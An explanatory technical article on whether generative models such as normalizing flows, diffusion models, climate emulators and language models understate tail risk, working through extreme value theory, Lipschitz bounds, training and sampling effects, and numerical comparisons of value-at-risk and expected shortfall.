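# Do generative models understate tail risk in AI-assisted risk assessment?

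## What is tail risk, and where do generative models enter its assessment?

Tail risk is the probability and size of losses from rare, extreme outcomes, such as a flood that overtops a dam or a market fall that ruins a fund. These outcomes form the tail of a probability distribution. Tail risk is hard to estimate because the historical record usually contains few such outcomes, and often none. Risk analysts increasingly use generative models, which learn a distribution from data and draw new samples from it. Samples are easy to generate in large numbers, but a model trained on data with few disasters may produce them too rarely or make them too small.

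Engineers size the spillways of the highest-risk British dams for a flood that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being exceeded in any year, according to Faulkner, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Improving PMP and PMF estimation for UK reservoir safety*. To estimate the rainfall that would cause such a flood, a designer might use ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that covers the 83 years from 1940 to 2022. A record of that length has less than a 1% chance of containing a 1-in-10,000-year event at a given site.

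For decades engineers avoided the problem by using "probable maximum precipitation", an estimate of the greatest rainfall physically possible at a place. But Faulkner and colleagues catalogued eight rainstorms in the UK and Ireland that exceeded these estimates. In the United States, the National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) recommended dropping the upper limit and defining the design rainfall by a very low annual probability, which analysts would estimate from large sets of climate simulations. The probability has to be very low because the country has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams, and a 1-in-10,000 standard would expose roughly two of them a year to catastrophic failure.

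Paciorek and Cooley (2025), in *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, tried a version of this with ACE2, a machine-learning emulator. An emulator learns to imitate a slower simulator or the observed system with much less computation. They used the published model, which had been trained on ERA5, to generate 10,560 years of weather. This gives the designer a sample longer than the return period of interest, but its rarest storms may not resemble those in the real atmosphere.

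### Quantiles, return periods and measures of loss

A quantile is the value that a quantity stays at or below with a given probability. If the 0.99 quantile of rainfall on a site's wettest day of the year is 150 mm, that day's rainfall stays at or below 150 mm in 99 years out of 100 on average. Hydrologists also describe this level by its return period, the average time between events at least that extreme, which here is 100 years. A 100-year event has a 1% chance of occurring in any year and about a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a century, so the term misleads people who expect one exactly every 100 years. A 10,000-year event has about a 1% chance of occurring in a century.

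In finance, value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss exceeded with a stated small probability, and expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the cases at or beyond the VaR. Suppose a trading book has 100 equally likely outcomes for tomorrow, and the five worst are losses of 10, 12, 15, 23 and 40 million dollars. If the smallest of those five is the cut-off, the 95% VaR is 10 million and the ES is 20 million. If the worst loss were 140 million instead of 40 million, the VaR would stay at 10 million but the ES would double to 40 million. A model can therefore get the VaR right while badly misjudging the losses beyond it. The Bank for International Settlements' market-risk standards require banks that use internal models to compute ES daily at the 97.5th percentile, so the average over the worst 2.5% of outcomes feeds directly into their capital requirements.

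### Extrapolating past the data

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with events at or beyond the edge of the record. Its central result is similar in spirit to the central limit theorem: for most familiar distributions, the part above a high enough threshold takes approximately one standard shape, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, review the theory for machine learning. If $X$ is the quantity and $u$ the threshold, the chance that $X$ passes the threshold by more than $y$, given that it passes it at all, is

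$$P(X > u + y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \gamma\,\frac{y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\gamma}, \qquad y \ge 0.$$

This is the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD). The scale $\sigma$ sets how large a typical excess is. The shape parameter $\gamma$ (some papers write $\xi$) sets how heavy the tail is, and its sign matters a great deal:

- When $\gamma$ is positive, the tail follows a power law. Moments of order above $1/\gamma$ are infinite, and at $\gamma \ge 1$ even the mean, and with it the ES, is infinite. Daily rainfall is a common example. Hernández, Guenni and Sansó, in *Extreme limit distribution of truncated models for daily rainfall*, estimated 0.30 and 0.12 at two Venezuelan gauges.
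- When $\gamma$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, an exponential decay. The normal distribution belongs here.
- When $\gamma$ is negative, the distribution has a finite upper limit, at $u - \sigma/\gamma$. Daily maximum temperature usually looks like this.

At a hypothetical site, daily rainfall exceeds $u = 100$ mm once every ten years on average, and $\sigma$ is 20 mm. Inverting the GPD gives the level with return period $T$ years as $u + \frac{\sigma}{\gamma}\left[(T/10)^{\gamma} - 1\right]$.

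| Shape parameter γ | 100-year rainfall | 10,000-year rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 137 mm | 175 mm (upper limit 200 mm) |
| 0 | 146 mm | 238 mm |
| 0.2 | 158 mm | 398 mm |

The 100-year levels are within 21 mm of each other, a difference that could easily be undetectable in 80 years of data, but the 10,000-year levels differ by more than a factor of two.

An older method works with block maxima, usually the largest value in each year. Their distribution approaches the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution,

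$$P(M \le x) \approx \exp\left\{-\left(1 + \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{s}\right)^{-1/\gamma}\right\},$$

where $M$ is the block maximum, $\mu$ and $s$ are its location and scale, and $\gamma$ is the same shape parameter as before. Block maxima waste data, since a year with three great storms contributes only one of them. Hydrologists also have a long habit of fixing $\gamma$ at zero, which gives the Gumbel distribution.

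A 1999 storm in Venezuela tested that habit. In one day that December, more than 410 mm of rain fell on the coast of Vargas state, almost three times the previous record. Coles and Pericchi (2003), in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, give an estimated death toll of 30,000. Sisson, Pericchi and Coles (2005), in *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards*, compared the return periods that different models fitted to earlier rainfall would have given for such a day. The best-fitting Gumbel distribution gave 17.6 million years. Estimating $\gamma$ from the data reduced this to 4,280 years, and averaging over all plausible parameter values, instead of using only the best-fitting ones, reduced it to 660. Using daily data and modelling the seasons separately reduced it to about 130. All these fits leave out the 1999 storm, but the analysts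 chose their methods knowing it had happened, so the last figure deserves less confidence than the direction of the changes.

Choosing the threshold in the GPD method requires judgement. The formula is exact only in the limit as the threshold rises, so a low threshold includes ordinary events and biases the estimate of $\gamma$, while a high one leaves few events and makes the estimate noisy. Paciorek and Cooley had enough emulated years to try ten thresholds at each location, keeping between 3,857 and 39 days. For rainfall, the estimates of $\gamma$ fell as the threshold rose, and the estimated extreme depths largely stabilised once the threshold left about 499 days or fewer. The same cut-off applied to an 83-year record would leave about four days. For temperature, the threshold hardly affected the results. Paciorek and Cooley leave open two explanations for the falling $\gamma$ in rainfall.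 Earlier studies may have overestimated it by using thresholds that were too low, or the emulator's rainfall may have a lighter tail than real rainfall.

### What "heavy-tailed" means

A tail is light if it falls off at least as fast as some exponential, and heavy if it falls off more slowly than every exponential. Equivalently, $X$ has a heavy upper tail when $E[e^{tX}]$ is infinite for every $t > 0$. Heavy-tailed distributions include all those with $\gamma > 0$ and some with $\gamma = 0$, such as the lognormal, which is the distribution of $e^Y$ when $Y$ is normal.

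A short calculation shows why lognormal data can pass for a power law at any threshold an analyst could realistically use. Let $h(x)$ be the density at $x$ divided by the probability of exceeding $x$. For a GPD, $1/h$ is a straight line with slope $\gamma$. Hernández and colleagues use a classical condition due to von Mises, under which $\gamma = 0$ if the slope of $1/h$ tends to zero far out in the tail. For a lognormal, the slope does tend to zero, but extremely slowly, roughly like $1/\ln x$. For the standard lognormal it is still about 0.21 at the level that one draw in a thousand exceeds, and 0.16 at one in a million, so the tail looks like that of a GPD with positive $\gamma$. The terminology is also confusing, because some authors, including Engelke and colleagues, call every tail with $\gamma = 0$ light.

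### Extremes that arrive together

Many disasters happen only when several things go wrong at once. Suppose two rivers feed one reservoir, and each has a 1% chance per year of exceeding its 100-year flood level. If the rivers are independent, both will do so in the same year once in 10,000 years on average. If they always flood together, this will happen once in 100 years on average. A model could therefore reproduce each river's flood risk perfectly and still misestimate the chance of both flooding in the same year by a factor of up to 100.

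Tail dependence is the tendency of several quantities to be extreme at the same time. The usual measure for a pair is

$$\chi = \lim_{q \to 1} \frac{P\big(F_1(X_1) > q,\ F_2(X_2) > q\big)}{1 - q},$$

where $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the two distribution functions. In words, $\chi$ is the chance that one quantity is beyond its $q$-quantile given that the other is beyond its own, as $q$ approaches 1. Ordinary correlation is a poor guide to it. Two jointly normal variables with a correlation of 0.9 have $\chi = 0$: far enough out, their extremes come apart. Stocks that drift together on quiet days and crash together in a panic need a model with $\chi > 0$, and a good match on the quiet days does not establish that.

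### Where generative models come in

Engelke and colleagues describe most generative models with one equation, $X = G(Z)$. $Z$ is a list of random numbers from a simple distribution, often the normal, and $G$ is a function, usually a neural network, trained until its outputs resemble the data. The analyst generates a new market scenario or storm by drawing a new $Z$ and applying $G$. The tail of $X$ depends on the tail of $Z$ and on what $G$ does to unusually large inputs, about which the training data contain little information.

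Generative models differ in how they build and train $G$. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains $G$ against a second network that tries to tell generated samples from real ones. A normalizing flow restricts $G$ to invertible functions, which lets the analyst compute the exact probability density of any sample. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and gradually removes it over many steps. In *Beyond the Norm*, Gu, Zhang and Wang (2025) survey the use of such methods to synthesize rare events in fields including finance, health, climate and energy. They warn that standard generators often favour samples near the centre of the distribution.

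Autoregressive emulators predict a system's next state from its current one, then use that prediction as the next input, building a long history from short steps. ACE2 uses six-hour steps. Paciorek and Cooley started it from 12 different days and ran it for 880 emulated years from each; one run took about 36 hours on a single graphics processor. Here $Z$ stands for the starting conditions and any noise the model adds during the run. Language models also work step by step, drawing one fragment of text at a time from a distribution over possible continuations. An analyst can use one to write crisis scenarios or ask it how likely a crisis is.

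Generative models do several jobs in risk assessment, and evidence about how well they do one may be of little use in judging another. A model can sample from a distribution, for example to estimate how often a site gets 300 mm of rain in a day over all the weather its climate can produce. It can also forecast what follows from a known state, such as this morning's atmosphere. An event can be extremely rare in the climate and still be likely tomorrow, so a model might forecast a record storm well from the conditions that precede it and yet almost never generate those conditions in a free run. A language model can also state a probability, such as a 2% chance of a pandemic, but that figure is a piece of text and need not come from a set of simulated futures in which a pandemic occurs one time in fifty.

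A model can understate a tail in several ways. It can make extreme events too rare or too mild, and the same error often does both. If the invented site above really has $\gamma = 0.2$ and a model has learned $\gamma = 0$, the model gives 238 mm of rain a return period of 10,000 years instead of about 770, and it puts the 10,000-year rainfall at 238 mm instead of 398 mm. A model can also get each quantity right but make their extremes coincide too rarely, as with the two rivers. Finally, it can give a reasonable central estimate but understate the uncertainty around it. In Paciorek and Cooley's results, the standard error on the 10,000-year rainfall is generally under 15% of the estimate, but it includes only the error from using a finite number of emulated years. More years from the same emulator would reduce the standard error without correcting any difference between the emulator and the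 real atmosphere.

Each of these errors can also overstate risk, and a single model can both overstate and understate it, for example by generating too many 50-year floods and no 5,000-year ones. Overstatement is easy to mistake for prudence. For San Juan in Puerto Rico, the cautious method that did much better on Vargas estimated the 1,000-year daily rainfall at well over a metre, compared with 312 mm from a best-fit Gumbel distribution. Sisson and colleagues concede that hydrologists might find such a figure physically unrealistic, and that building to overly conservative levels may be unaffordable.

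## Why might a trained model produce tails that are too thin?

Most generative models start from normally distributed noise, which contains very few extreme values. Only about one draw in 3.5 million lands more than five standard deviations above the mean. The network must stretch this noise strongly to produce a heavy tail, but many common networks can stretch it only by a limited factor, which rules out a heavy tail. Even a network that could produce the right tail may not learn it, because rare events contribute so little to the training loss. Users can also thin an accurate tail through how they draw samples or by training a new model on generated data.

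### The Lipschitz theorem

A Lipschitz map is a function whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple $L$ of the change in its input. In one dimension, its slope never exceeds $L$ in size. Many neural networks are Lipschitz, including those built from weighted sums and ReLUs, functions that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. Such a network is Lipschitz because it consists of finitely many linear pieces, as Lafon, Naveau and Fablet (2023) note in *A VAE Approach to Sample Multivariate Extremes*. If it has only one input variable, it is a straight line beyond its last kink.

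Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2019), in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, proved that a Lipschitz map of light-tailed noise always has a light-tailed output. The one-dimensional case takes a few lines. Suppose the noise $Z$ is light-tailed on both sides, so that $E[e^{\lambda |Z|}]$ is finite for some $\lambda > 0$, and let the map $T$ have Lipschitz constant $L$. Then $T(Z) \le T(0) + L|Z|$. Setting $t = \lambda / L$ gives

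$$E\big[e^{tT(Z)}\big] \le e^{tT(0)}\, E\big[e^{\lambda |Z|}\big] < \infty.$$

If $T(Z)$ had a heavy upper tail, the left side would be infinite for every positive $t$. So the tail is light.

For normal noise, the same inequality gives a stronger bound. The output can exceed $T(0) + Lz$ only if the noise exceeds $z$ in size, so the probability of this is at most twice that for a normal distribution with mean $T(0)$ and standard deviation $L$. The output's tail is therefore eventually thinner than any exponential tail.

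Jaini and colleagues extended the theorem to several dimensions and showed that it covers popular normalizing flows, including Real-NVP and Glow, in the versions that people usually train. To test it, they drew 10,000 points from a two-dimensional Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail, and trained a Real-NVP flow on half of them. The tail coefficient, estimated from how fast the extreme quantiles grew, was 0.81 for the target and 0.15 for both the trained flow and the normal noise that the flow transforms. These estimates are rough, since the exact limits are 0.5 for the target and 0 for normal noise, but the flow's tail clearly matched its noise rather than its data. On test data, the log-likelihoods of the true and learned distributions differed by only 0.13, so the usual measure of fit barely showed the mismatch.

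Other types of model have the same limitation. A variational autoencoder (VAE) draws a noise vector, computes a mean and a standard deviation from it, and draws its output from the normal distribution they define. Lafon and colleagues proved that each output of a standard VAE is light-tailed. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (Pachebat, 2026) extends the argument to typical GANs and to the denoising networks inside diffusion models.

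Diffusion models have a further problem that would remain even if the network were perfect. Training adds normal noise to the data until the result looks like pure noise. But as Fassina, Cardoso and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalizing Score-based generative models for Heavy-tailed Distributions*, heavy-tailed data stay heavy-tailed however much normal noise one adds. The noised data look normal in the middle but have a power-law tail far out, while the generator starts from noise that is normal everywhere. Hammani and Boyer (2026) proved in *From Global to Tail Convergence* that, for a power-law target, starting from normal noise produces a tail no heavier than a normal distribution's, even if every denoising step is exact.

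They also proved that the overall error from the mismatched start shrinks exponentially as the noising process gets longer. They measured this error by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. A diffusion model can therefore get arbitrarily close to its target by this measure and still have the wrong kind of tail.

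### A worked example

Take a target with $P(X > x) = x^{-3}$ for $x \ge 1$. Its shape parameter is 1/3, slightly above the 0.30 estimated for daily rainfall at one of the Venezuelan gauges. If $\Phi$ is the distribution function of the standard normal, the increasing map that turns normal noise into this target is

$$T(z) = \big(1 - \Phi(z)\big)^{-1/3}.$$

In Jaini and colleagues' general formula, the slope of such a map at $z$ is the noise density at $z$ divided by the target density at $T(z)$. Far out in the tail, the target density falls much more slowly than the noise density, so each further step of the same size in the noise must produce a larger step in the output.

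| Chance of exceeding | Noise value | Correct output | Slope needed | Output if the slope stays at 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 22 | 28 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 100 | 165 | 15 |

The last column describes a model that is exactly right up to the 1-in-100 level and then continues in a straight line. Its one-in-a-million value is 15 instead of 100. Under the true distribution, about 1 in 3,100 draws exceeds 15. The model assigns values above 100 a probability of about 1 in $10^{142}$, so no feasible number of samples would contain one.

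If the noise is instead uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, the output has a finite upper limit, because a map with Lipschitz constant $L$ can change by at most $L$ over that interval. Values above the limit have probability zero.

### Extremes in several quantities

Feeding the network heavy-tailed noise can get around the theorem, as a later section discusses, but it limits the joint extremes the network can produce. Suppose a ReLU network turns $n$ independent heavy-tailed inputs into losses on several assets. Lafon and colleagues proved that, as the total loss grows, the proportions in which it falls on the assets concentrate on at most $n$ combinations.

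This happens because a huge total almost always comes from one huge input, while the other inputs stay ordinary. When that input is large enough, the network is linear in it, so the losses grow in fixed proportions. A generator with two inputs would have at most two kinds of extreme crash. The first asset might take 70% of the loss in one kind and 20% in the other, whereas real crashes might divide the loss in any proportion. An analyst who checked each asset separately could find every tail correct, even though the generator almost never produced the combination that would ruin a particular portfolio and produced other combinations far too often.

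The practical importance of this is less clear. A generator with several hundred inputs can have several hundred limiting directions, which might cover the realistic ones well enough. The theorem also does not give the size of loss at which the directions start to concentrate.

### Training on average losses

Even a network that can produce the right tail still has to learn it. Normalizing flows usually learn by maximizing the average log-density the model assigns to the training data. In that average, an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a weight of 1 in 10,000.

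If a model is correct except that it makes a 1-in-10,000 event ten times too rare and spreads the missing probability in proportion over everything else, its expected loss rises by about 0.00014. Correcting this tenfold error therefore reduces expected loss only as much as correcting a normal distribution whose centre is off by less than 2% of its standard deviation. A training set of 10,000 points also has a 37% chance of containing no such event, and in that case the training loss improves when the model removes probability from the region where the event would have been.

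Likelihood training imposes a very large penalty, through the log-density, when a model gives almost no probability to an extreme in the data, but this doesn't help with extremes that the data do not contain. Engelke and colleagues note that flexible models such as neural networks behave arbitrarily where they have no data.

Zhao, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diachronic Sample Integration* that likelihood training and score matching (the usual way to train diffusion models) both provide little reliable signal about the tail. The tail then depends on random fluctuations in the last steps of training. A single checkpoint, a saved copy of the network's parameters, may produce a tail that stops too early or one with unrealistically large extremes. The lack of signal therefore better explains why tails are unreliable than why they would be too thin.

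### Shrinkage under squared error

Training on squared error pushes a model toward tails that are too thin. The forecast that minimizes expected squared error is the conditional mean, the average of all the outcomes that could follow from the available information, and averages vary less than individual outcomes.

Suppose the quantity to forecast is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a model forecasts its conditional mean, which explains 80% of the variance. The forecasts then have a variance of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.894. A forecast of 4 is 4.47 of these smaller standard deviations above the mean, and forecasts exceed that level about 3.9 times in a million. The real quantity exceeds 4 about 32 times in a million, or about eight times as often. The shortfall in the forecasts grows from a factor of 1.8 at two sigma to 3.4 at three sigma and 25 at five sigma.

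Each of these forecasts may be the best possible one, but together they are not samples of what could happen, so counting the extremes among them gives too few. To get the right number, a forecaster has to put back the 20% of the variance that the average removed. Many AI weather models train on some form of squared error, which helps to explain why their forecasts are smooth.

Diffusion models also train on squared error, but this does not shrink their output in the same way. At each step the network estimates the average of the clean samples that could have produced a noisy one, and the correct next step depends on exactly this average. If the estimates are accurate, the whole sequence of steps restores the full variance, but accurate estimates are hard to get where data are sparse.

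### Learning from heavy-tailed data

What the denoising network has to learn amounts to the score: the gradient of the log-density of the noised data, which points towards regions where data are denser. Yu and Yu (2026), in *Diffusion Models with Heavy-Tailed Targets*, worked out how fast one can learn the score from $n$ training points in $d$ dimensions, at a given noise level. If the target's tail is exponential or lighter, the mean squared error falls roughly like $1/n$. This also holds for some heavier tails, such as those that decay like $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$. For a power law with shape parameter $\gamma$, the error falls only like

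$$n^{-1/(1 + d\gamma)}.$$

Yu and Yu write this with a different index, also called γ, which grows as the tail gets lighter.

With an exponential tail, cutting the error tenfold takes about ten times as much data. With a power-law tail of $\gamma = 1/3$, as in the worked example, it takes about 22 times as much in one dimension and about 22,000 times as much in ten. This is because the region containing nearly all the probability grows only logarithmically with the sample size for an exponential distribution. For a power law, it grows as a power of the sample size, so the available points are spread thinly over a very large volume.

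Yu and Yu also proved a nearly matching lower bound, so no method can do much better on every distribution of this kind. A particular distribution may have extra structure that makes it easier to learn, and weather and market data surely have some. The result also concerns error averaged over the whole distribution. It shows that a diffusion model trained on power-law data is less accurate for a given sample size, but not whether the generated tail will be too thin or too fat.

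### Sampling settings

Even if a model has learned the tail perfectly, its outputs will understate tail risk if the user's sampling settings favor likely text. One setting, the temperature $\tau$, raises each continuation's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Temperatures below one make likely continuations likelier, which tends to give more coherent text. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 90% and 10% for two possible continuations become 98.8% and 1.2%. If a crisis scenario needs three such unlikely turns in a row, its probability drops from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 550,000. Another common setting discards the least likely continuations, for example all those outside the top 95% of the probability, so a turn with a 1% chance may never occur.

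Image generators have similar settings. Users of GANs sometimes redraw any noise value beyond a cut-off, because less extreme values give more convincing pictures. With a cut-off at two standard deviations, even the exact map in the worked example would never produce a value above about 3.5, although 2.3% of the true values are larger.

Diffusion models often use guidance, which steers samples towards a condition such as a text description. The sampler computes the score with and without the condition and exaggerates the difference. Suppose outcomes are normal with a standard deviation of 2 overall and 1 under the condition, with the same mean. If the sampler triples the difference between the two scores, its target distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.63. Outcomes more than three units above the mean then become about 1,300 times rarer than they should be under the condition.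 Real guided samplers only approximate this target, and a condition such as "record-breaking storm" would make extremes more common.

These settings all improve the typical sample, which is what most users want. A risk analyst who knows they are on can usually switch them off, so they are the easiest cause of thin tails to remove.

### Retraining on generated data

Generated data can also end up in the next model's training set. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models, the tails of the original distribution disappear, an effect known as model collapse (recounted in *Anchored or Drifting*, 2026).

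When each model trains on the previous model's output, rare events tend to disappear first. Suppose disasters make up 0.1% of the real data, and each new model trains on 1,000 samples from the previous one and reproduces the frequencies in them. The first set of samples has a 37% chance of containing no disasters. If it contains none, the next model gives disasters a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain can recover them. The frequencies of common events fluctuate too, but they are very unlikely to reach zero. Over many chains, the average frequency of disasters stays at 0.1%, because some chains produce too many disasters while a growing number produce none. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes retraining similarly, as a random walk in which the model's parameters tend to move further from their true values with every round.

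The most alarming results came from experiments under extreme conditions. According to *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), tails collapsed in early image experiments after five to ten generations of training on generated data alone. The paper considers one to three rounds, with generated data making up at most half of the mix, to be closer to practice. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable with purely generated data, but that developers can mitigate it by accumulating real data from round to round or by keeping the proportion of real data high enough. In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) derived a minimum rate of fresh human data that is guaranteed to prevent collapse. They note that an earlier bound can become meaningless in very high dimensions, as with language models.

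A method that prevents model collapse may not preserve the tail. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several of the eight definitions of model collapse that researchers have used, and loss of tail data is only one of them. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) describes a method of mixing in real data that keeps test error bounded over any number of rounds. But test error is an average, so a model could lose its rarest events without changing it much.

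Even a direct count of rare cases can mislead. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly retrained an image generator on a mixture of real and generated pictures of clothing, slightly perturbing some of the generated ones each time. Handbags were the rare class. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The perturbations had pushed other items across the classifier's boundary and scattered the real bags. By analogy, a market generator could keep producing the right number of events classified as crashes while those events looked less and less like real crashes.

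Retraining matters more for some models than others. It does not affect the climate emulator ACE2, which was trained on the ERA5 record and not on its own output. Language models are more exposed because, as Marchi and colleagues observe, developers now routinely train them on synthetic text.

### How far the argument reaches

The Lipschitz theorem describes the tail in the limit, but risk analysts work with finite quantiles. A Lipschitz map with a maximum slope of 165 can match every quantile in the worked example up to the one-in-a-million level. If it then continues in a straight line, it puts the one-in-a-billion value at about 305 instead of 1,000, but this error matters only to analysts who need that value. Hammani and Boyer's results on diffusion models similarly imply that a longer noising process moves the point where the tail goes wrong further out.

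In practice, the data will probably limit the model's accuracy in the tail before the architecture does. Suppose the training set has 10,000 points, and the map is exactly right up to the 1-in-10,000 level, where its slope is 28. If the map continues at that slope, it gives a one-in-a-million value of 51, about half the correct value. A steeper map would have been more accurate, but nothing in the data would have led training to produce one.

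The theorem also does not apply to non-Lipschitz maps. Jaini and colleagues found that flows built from higher-order polynomials learned heavy tails in the experiment where Real-NVP failed. Some standard flows originally contained an exponential and could also produce heavy tails, but training became unstable, so developers replaced the exponential with a bounded function. The limitation is therefore partly a result of that choice. Applying an exponential or similar function after the network, as Pachebat proposes, removes this limitation more safely.

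The theorem is of little use for models that work step by step. If each step magnifies differences by at most 10%, a run of 100 steps can still magnify them by a factor of almost 14,000, and an 880-year run of ACE2 has about 1.3 million steps. Language models draw from a finite vocabulary instead of stretching a noise variable, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to the probabilities in their answers. Finding out whether such models have thin tails requires experiments.

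The same architecture can also make a tail too fat. Many flows are Lipschitz in both directions, so they can neither stretch nor compress the noise by more than a fixed factor. *Stick-Breaking Mixture Normalizing Flows with Component-Wise Tail Adaptation for Variational Inference* (Han, Hwang and Chang, 2025) restates a theorem that such maps preserve the type of tail. Normal noise therefore gives a tail of the normal type whatever the target is. That tail is too thin for daily rainfall but too fat for daily maximum temperature, which has a finite upper limit, so the model would produce physically impossible temperatures.

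Heavy-tailed noise can make a model overstate extremes. Hammani and Boyer showed that if the noise has a heavier tail than the target, the generated extremes are too large by a factor that grows without limit as events get rarer. With noise of shape 2/3 and a target of shape 1/3, that factor grows tenfold for events a thousand times rarer. Han and colleagues proved that when a network mixes inputs with different tails, the heaviest tail dominates, so a model of rainfall and wind could give wind the heavier tail of rainfall.

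Finally, a flexible model can fit chance features of its training data. A 1-in-1,000-year flood has about a 10% chance of appearing in a 100-year record. If it does, a model that reproduces the frequencies in the record will give it a return period of about 100 years, which overstates its probability tenfold. In the other 90% of cases, the model will give it a probability of zero. Averaged over many sites with independent records, the two errors cancel. At any single site, however, the model is about nine times as likely to understate the risk as to overstate it.

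## How much does a tail that is too thin change a risk estimate?

The size of the error depends mainly on how rare the event is. It also depends on whether the analyst is estimating the size of a loss, its probability or an average over many losses. Suppose losses above some threshold really follow a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) with shape parameter γ = 0.3, but a generative model has learned an exponential tail, γ = 0. Both tails have the same scale σ and the same probability of a loss passing the threshold, so they match where the tail begins. From here on, losses are excesses over the threshold in units of σ. If σ is 2 million dollars, a loss of 10 means 20 million dollars above the threshold.

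The example's shape of γ = 0.3 is at the mild end of the range estimated for daily river flow in the Ohio basin. Gamage, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Generative Models for Extreme Events via CVaR-Penalized Wasserstein Gradient Flows*, estimated tail indices between 1.05 and 3.34 for 64 series of these flows. The tail index is 1/γ, so their estimates put γ between 0.30 and 0.95.

### The worked comparison

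With σ = 1, the GPD gives an excess above $x$ the probability $(1+\gamma x)^{-1/\gamma}$, or $e^{-x}$ when γ = 0. Inverting this gives the level that one exceedance in $N$ passes:

$$x_N = \frac{N^{\gamma} - 1}{\gamma}, \qquad \text{or } \ln N \text{ when } \gamma = 0.$$

For the expected shortfall (ES) beyond that level, the formula in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (2018) simplifies to

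$$\mathrm{ES}_N = \frac{x_N + 1}{1 - \gamma}, \qquad \gamma < 1.$$

For the 1-in-100 exceedance, $100^{0.3}$ is 3.98, so the true level is 2.98/0.3 = 9.9 and the true ES is 10.9/0.7 = 15.6. The model's level is ln 100 = 4.6, and its ES is 5.6.

| One exceedance in | True level | Model's level | True ES | Model's ES | Factor by which the model understates the probability of the true level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
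| 10 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 4.6 | 15.6 | 5.6 | about 200 |
| 1,000 | 23.1 | 6.9 | 34.5 | 7.9 | about 11 million |
| 10,000 | 49.5 | 9.2 | 72.1 | 10.2 | about 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Each tenfold step in the table more than doubles the true level but adds only 2.3 to the model's, so the gap keeps widening. The error looks much worse as a probability than as a size. If losses pass the threshold once a year on average, the model's 100-year loss is about half the true value of 9.9, but the model estimates that a loss of 9.9 occurs only once in about 20,700 years. Both figures reflect the same mistake, so a claim that a model understates risk "200-fold" is hard to interpret unless one knows whether it refers to probability or size.

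A tail that is too thin understates ES, the average loss beyond a quantile, by more than it understates the quantile itself. At the 1-in-100 level, the true quantile is 2.2 times the model's and the true ES is 2.8 times the model's. This is because, under the model's exponential tail, losses that pass a threshold exceed it by 1 unit on average, however high the threshold is. Under the true distribution, the average excess grows with the threshold, and it is 5.7 for losses beyond the 1-in-100 quantile of 9.9. A bank that sets its capital by ES is therefore more exposed to this error than one that uses VaR at the same level.

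### Why agreement at moderate levels is weak evidence

The 200-fold figure assumes that the model has the right scale at the threshold. A trained model might instead match the average excess, which is 1/(1 − 0.3) = 1.43. An exponential tail with that average is more accurate in the far tail, but still too thin there. Its 1-in-10 level is 3.29, less than 1% below the true 3.32, but its 1-in-100 level is 6.6 instead of 9.9, and its 1-in-1,000 level is 9.9 instead of 23.1. It makes a loss of 9.9 about ten times too rare, and a loss of 23.1 about 11,000 times too rare. It also overstates the median excess, at 0.99 instead of 0.77, so an analyst who checked only ordinary exceedances might think the model was cautious.

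A validation at the 1-in-10 level therefore puts no useful limit on the error at the 1-in-1,000 level, unless the analyst also assumes something about the shape of the tail between them. The GPD is one such assumption, but the effect of any error in γ still grows with the distance of the extrapolation. Far into the tail, the level is roughly proportional to $N^{\gamma}$, so an estimate of γ that is 0.1 too low makes the level too low by a factor of roughly $N^{0.1}$, which is 1.6 for $N$ = 100 and 2.5 for $N$ = 10,000. Gupta and Deo (2026), in *Simulating Stress Laws under Extremal Dependence*, found the same pattern for a generator of financial stress scenarios. In their error bound, the term for a misjudged tail index is multiplied by an extra factor, the logarithm of the ratio between the target level and the training threshold.

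### Infinite means and variances

The average excess of a generalized Pareto distribution with scale σ and shape γ is σ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. When γ ≥ 1, the true mean and expected shortfall are infinite, but a model with an exponential tail still gives finite values, and an analyst could not tell from its output that they are wrong.

Several kinds of loss may be in this range. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects published tail indices, including values of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and nuclear accidents, which correspond to a γ of about 1.4 to 1.7. Epidemic deaths may be another case. In a study of banks' operational losses, such as fraud and system failures, six of eight business lines fell in the infinite-mean range, but the result was statistically significant for only two. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto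 models* (2024) concedes that no one can be sure a real dataset came from an infinite-mean distribution, even when one fits best.

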